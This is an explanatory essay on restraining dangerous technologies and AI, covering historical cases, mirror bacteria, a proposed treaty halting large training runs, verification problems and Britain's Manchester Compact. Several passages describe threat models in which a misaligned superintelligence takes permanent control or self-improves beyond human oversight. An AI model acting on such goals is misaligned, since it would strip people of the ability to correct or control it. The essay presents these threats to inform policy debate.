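Hacking, by contrast, is hard to separate from ordinary programming skill. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A developer could filter hacking manuals out of the training data, but a model that can repair a program can usually also find ways to break it. Removing that ability would also remove much of what programmers pay for. The same probably applies to deception and manipulation,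 which draw on what a model learns about people from ordinary novels and conversations.

Anyone who wants to publish the weights of a very good programming model therefore has no reliable way to remove its hacking ability first. They can wait until software companies have used similar closed models to fix the most serious flaws in their software, or publish a weaker model.

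## 2000 to 2026: the case for not building more powerful AI

If developers can't separate a dangerous ability such as hacking from the useful skills around it, one remaining option is not to train the more powerful model. The computer scientist Bill Joy made an early version of this argument in his 2000 Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and spread out of control. He did not think anyone could build a reliable shield against them. In a passage quoted in Verfassungsblog, he wrote that the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment", which meant "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous".

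In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a milder aim called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. This changes the order in which inventions arrive without requiring anyone to give one up for good. Suppose engineered pandemics will become easy to start in five years, but good defences, such as very fast vaccine production, will take eight. The world would be exposed for three years. Delaying the danger by one year and speeding up the defences by two would close the gap.

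This is easier to accept than relinquishment, but somebody still has to distinguish protective technologies from dangerous ones, and some technologies are both, such as an AI model that finds software flaws.

### Technologies that people left alone

Maas's 2022 survey, in Verfassungsblog, collected cases that suggest a technology can be held back even when it has money or military power behind it, which many people doubt. Besides unbuilt nuclear weapons, it covers projects such as OGAS, a national computer network that Soviet officials planned and then dropped. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

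Maas found that concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure explained only a few of these cases, and that cost, infighting and rival technologies explained many others. The survey is therefore better evidence that technologies are not inevitable than that danger stops them. Some of the cases were only delays. For example, research on neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have lost decades because early hardware and funding favoured a different approach.

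Maas considers the list a low estimate. Historians can count only documented projects, and people remember terrible weapons much better than cancelled ones. But the list also includes ideas, like Teller's giant bomb, that never had a customer.

Maas also identified three features that seem to have helped past restraint and that are weaker or missing in AI:

- The technology took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way.
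- A single institution controlled it.
- The public disliked it.

The nuclear-powered cruise missile had the first two, so the Pentagon could cancel it with one decision. By contrast, AI companies in several countries sell each new model while they develop the next.

The research group AI Impacts looked for cases with a stronger temptation. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm it might do to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger:

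| Technology | Estimated value at stake | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion | Climate scientists and activists opposed even research |
| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in some countries | Public fear led to bans, and to safety rules that raised American building costs tenfold |
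| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Covid vaccines more than a month sooner, saving many thousands of lives | Medical ethics, enforced by review boards |

In all three cases, social disapproval was powerful, especially when regulators backed it. Regulators also had reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something good. Limiting the use of each technology then slowed its improvement. Nuclear plants had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but from about 1970 companies built fewer and so had fewer chances to learn.

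Scientists had the most influence early on. Once the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

AI Impacts doubts that these cases prove as much as the sums suggest, because the benefits were spread so widely that few people had a strong reason to pursue them. Pfizer might not have earned much more by finishing its vaccine a month earlier, whereas an AI company can charge for a better model immediately. A forbidden AI project is also harder to recognise than a nuclear power station, since a data centre training a model looks much like one updating a search engine. And a norm that most people follow may not be enough if a single system can endanger everybody.

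These cases also suggest that restraint can do harm, since social disapproval can stop useful technologies as well as dangerous ones. AI Impacts considers public support for current nuclear safety rules a grave mistake, and slower vaccine trials probably led to more deaths.

### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, a technology with more of the features Maas identified. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution can't flip all of a cell's molecules at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

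In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against building mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules and might barely react to reversed ones. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Some ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, so their mirror versions could probably survive outside a laboratory. In the worst case, they would spread across the world and kill a large share of people, animals and plants.

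Some of the scientists had hoped to make mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Most of the group at first doubted the danger. This makes their warning more convincing, although they acknowledge uncertainty in their analysis.

They considered weakening the bacteria, as biologists had agreed to do at Asilomar. They rejected this because evolution or human error could defeat the safeguard, and anyone who had the weakened bacteria could fairly easily engineer a version without the weakness. The benefits of mirror bacteria are also small. Mirror molecules may be useful as long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living cell.

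Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended against doing or funding research aimed at creating mirror life. They also want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Someone who broke this limit would still be several difficult steps from creating mirror life. Research on individual mirror molecules would continue freely, as would most work on building ordinary cells from scratch.

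The journalist Tom Ireland reported in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (July 2026) that no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years to create a mirror organism.

Policy on mirror life in 2026 is mostly advice. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board recommended international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. In November RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), an introduction for officials who may be new to the subject. Researchers, funders and policymakers have signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. An article in Think Global Health argues that scientists' self-restraint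 must now become lasting policy, because it would be hard to stop a determined person once the technology was feasible. Restraint is easy for now, since nobody has a product to sell or an obvious rival to beat.

### A treaty to stop large training runs

AI companies sell products and compete with each other, and appeals for restraint have had little effect on them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies paused. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

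In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worked out what a ban on building superintelligence might involve. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They argue that developers cannot precisely choose the goals of the AI systems they train or check what those systems have learned. They also argue that a system far more capable than people could, if it had the wrong goals, take control permanently, leaving no chance to correct the mistake.

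The United States and China would lead the treaty. It would measure training by the total number of arithmetic operations used:

- **Training:** Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.
- **Chips:** Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.
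- **Research:** Governments would prohibit work that makes general AI more capable or that makes the treaty harder to verify. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

The training limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another as large.

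The limits on chips and training work together. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed for 8-bit numbers would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years, so a small unmonitored group of chips is not much of a threat by itself. But if 100 such groups could work together over the internet without losing speed, they would reach 10^24 in about a week. This is one reason for restricting research on distributed training, which splits a training run among several places.

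Inspectors would interview AI researchers, encourage whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think these checks are feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls and sanctions, and members could eventually take stronger action to disrupt a project. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the safety problems. Scher and colleagues accept that governments aren't ready to agree to such a treaty and suggest starting with openness and confidence-building.

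### Why a halt would have to come early

The treaty restricts training much more than it restricts running finished models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), published in August by the same institute, explains why. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A hundred thousand H100s use about 70 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide, while eight use less than six kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles.

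A developer who regretted training a dangerous model could delete it, but could not prove to another country that every copy was gone. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also spreads copies over many chips and saves earlier versions. Even if inspectors had reliable training logs, the developer might have secretly extracted a copy, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem.

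Inspectors accounted for South Africa's uranium, but they could not use the same method to check that every copy of a model had been deleted, because copying a model uses up no scarce material. A company can still roll back a model for its own purposes, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a government that needs to convince a rival that a model is gone has a much stronger reason not to train it in the first place.

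Waiting also makes training harder to police, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates of the reduction that range from 3 times to 60 times a year. For a run that needs 100,000 chips today, and assuming the same chips and the same training time, the number needed later would be:

| Years from now | Progress of 3 times a year | Progress of 60 times a year |
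|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,333 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 11,111 | 28 |
| 4 | 1,235 | fewer than 1 |
| 8 | 15 | fewer than 1 |

If the chips were H100s, the run would fall below the treaty's 16-chip limit after about eight years at the slower rate, or just over two at the faster one. A treaty that controlled chips but not research might therefore not work for long, though nobody knows which estimate is closer. This is the best argument for restricting research, which the proposal itself describes as normally a bad idea.

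Barnett lists 15 developments that could make a halt harder and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including continued improvement in training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments could keep the option of a halt open by requiring chips to report their location, encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and preventing the spread of chipmaking equipment. Barnett argues that these steps would cost relatively little and not commit anyone to a halt.

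Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows in advance where the point of no return is, so a government that follows this advice can't tell whether it is acting much too early. It may also act late. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can do enough AI research to help create a catastrophic successor, and restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less once such models existed.

### If one country builds it anyway

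Without a treaty, one country might get far enough ahead in building powerful AI to dominate the others, and its rivals might attack before it finished. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure its rivals. Restraint here means a commitment not to threaten other countries' survival, which the United States could make while still building powerful AI.

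An aggressive government would make the same promise as a peaceful one to avoid being attacked, so a promise is not enough. Costly gestures have a similar problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dominating its rivals is worth 500 to an aggressive government. It would spend 100 on a goodwill gesture if that gave it time to finish. A deposit of 100 that it would lose only by attacking is better, because it makes attacking less attractive, but the government would still gain 400. The deposit would have to exceed 500, and AI might make a country so rich that no deposit was large enough.

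A government's intentions can change when voters replace it or when it acquires so much power. Patell and Guest therefore consider ways to make domination impossible. The United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for domination, or that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But developers can't yet make a model refuse reliably, and rivals would struggle to confirm that no secret model existed. Even a system that was good only at science might invent a decisive weapon.

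Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a less extreme situation, in which rivals are unsure whether AI can bring such dominance or whether the United States wants it. They think several partial assurances together might then prevent a war. That is plausible, but their analysis also strengthens the case for agreed limits, because a country that hasn't built the system doesn't have to prove what it would do with it, although it still has to prove that it has no secret data centres.

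### Objections to a halt

The most obvious drawback of not building more powerful AI is losing whatever good it would do. Suppose it would save a million lives a year. A 20-year halt would then mean 20 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the halt would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. People who put that chance at 10% will probably find the halt easy to accept. Those who put it at 0.1% should reject the halt even if it would remove the risk completely, at least if they count only people alive now. Nobody has a reliable way to measure the probability, which is a large part of why the two sides can't settle the argument.

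Advanced AI might also protect people from other catastrophes, as Maas points out, so a halt could increase some risks. Some AI companies hope to use AI to solve the safety problem, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that a system capable of solving it might already be too dangerous to trust. They also doubt that society can rely on building defences, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper to carry out than to stop.

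Rivals are a more practical obstacle. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Raschka's calculation for December 2026 suggests it would now take about three months. A pact between only the United States and China might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up, so it would eventually need to include nearly every country.

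The terms would also have to seem fair. Hatz reports a warning by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's advantage, as the Soviet Union believed the Baruch Plan did. A halt would leave the United States with more and better chips than China but stop it from using them to extend its lead in models, so each government would have a reason to object.

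Critics also fear that the treaty would give governments too much power, since officials would track chips, approve training runs and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that without a halt, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. This assumes that the superintelligence would obey its makers, which Scher and colleagues think unlikely. It is still a fair reply to critics who expect superintelligence to be safe, because they have to explain who would control it. Independent oversight and narrow legal powers would reduce the danger from the treaty, but a government that already abused its powers could abuse these too.

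The treaty would be easiest to verify at large commercial data centres. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few places, but the number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. Smugglers may have taken 140,000 chips into China in 2024, which is more than Barnett's upper figure for a leading training run. Those chips probably went to many buyers, and a government that gathered them in one place would risk discovery through their power use. Military bases would be the hardest places to check, because inspectors looking for chips might learn other secrets. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but their inspectors were counting missiles, which are much harder to hide than chips.

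### Britain's Manchester Compact

The British government has proposed something much milder than a halt. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

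- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these limits the size of a training run, so the compact is mainly an attempt to secure AI. But Burnham's reasons resemble the case for a halt. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

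If that is right, developers cannot yet show that their next models will meet the first guardrail. A strict version of the compact would forbid them to build those models until they could, while a loose one would let them continue building them and report their difficulties. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

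The compact could still help governments that later wanted a halt. Incident reports and independent checks would give them more information about what new models can do, which Barnett also recommends. But the four guardrails do not mention chip tracking, and without it a government could not verify that its rivals had stopped training.
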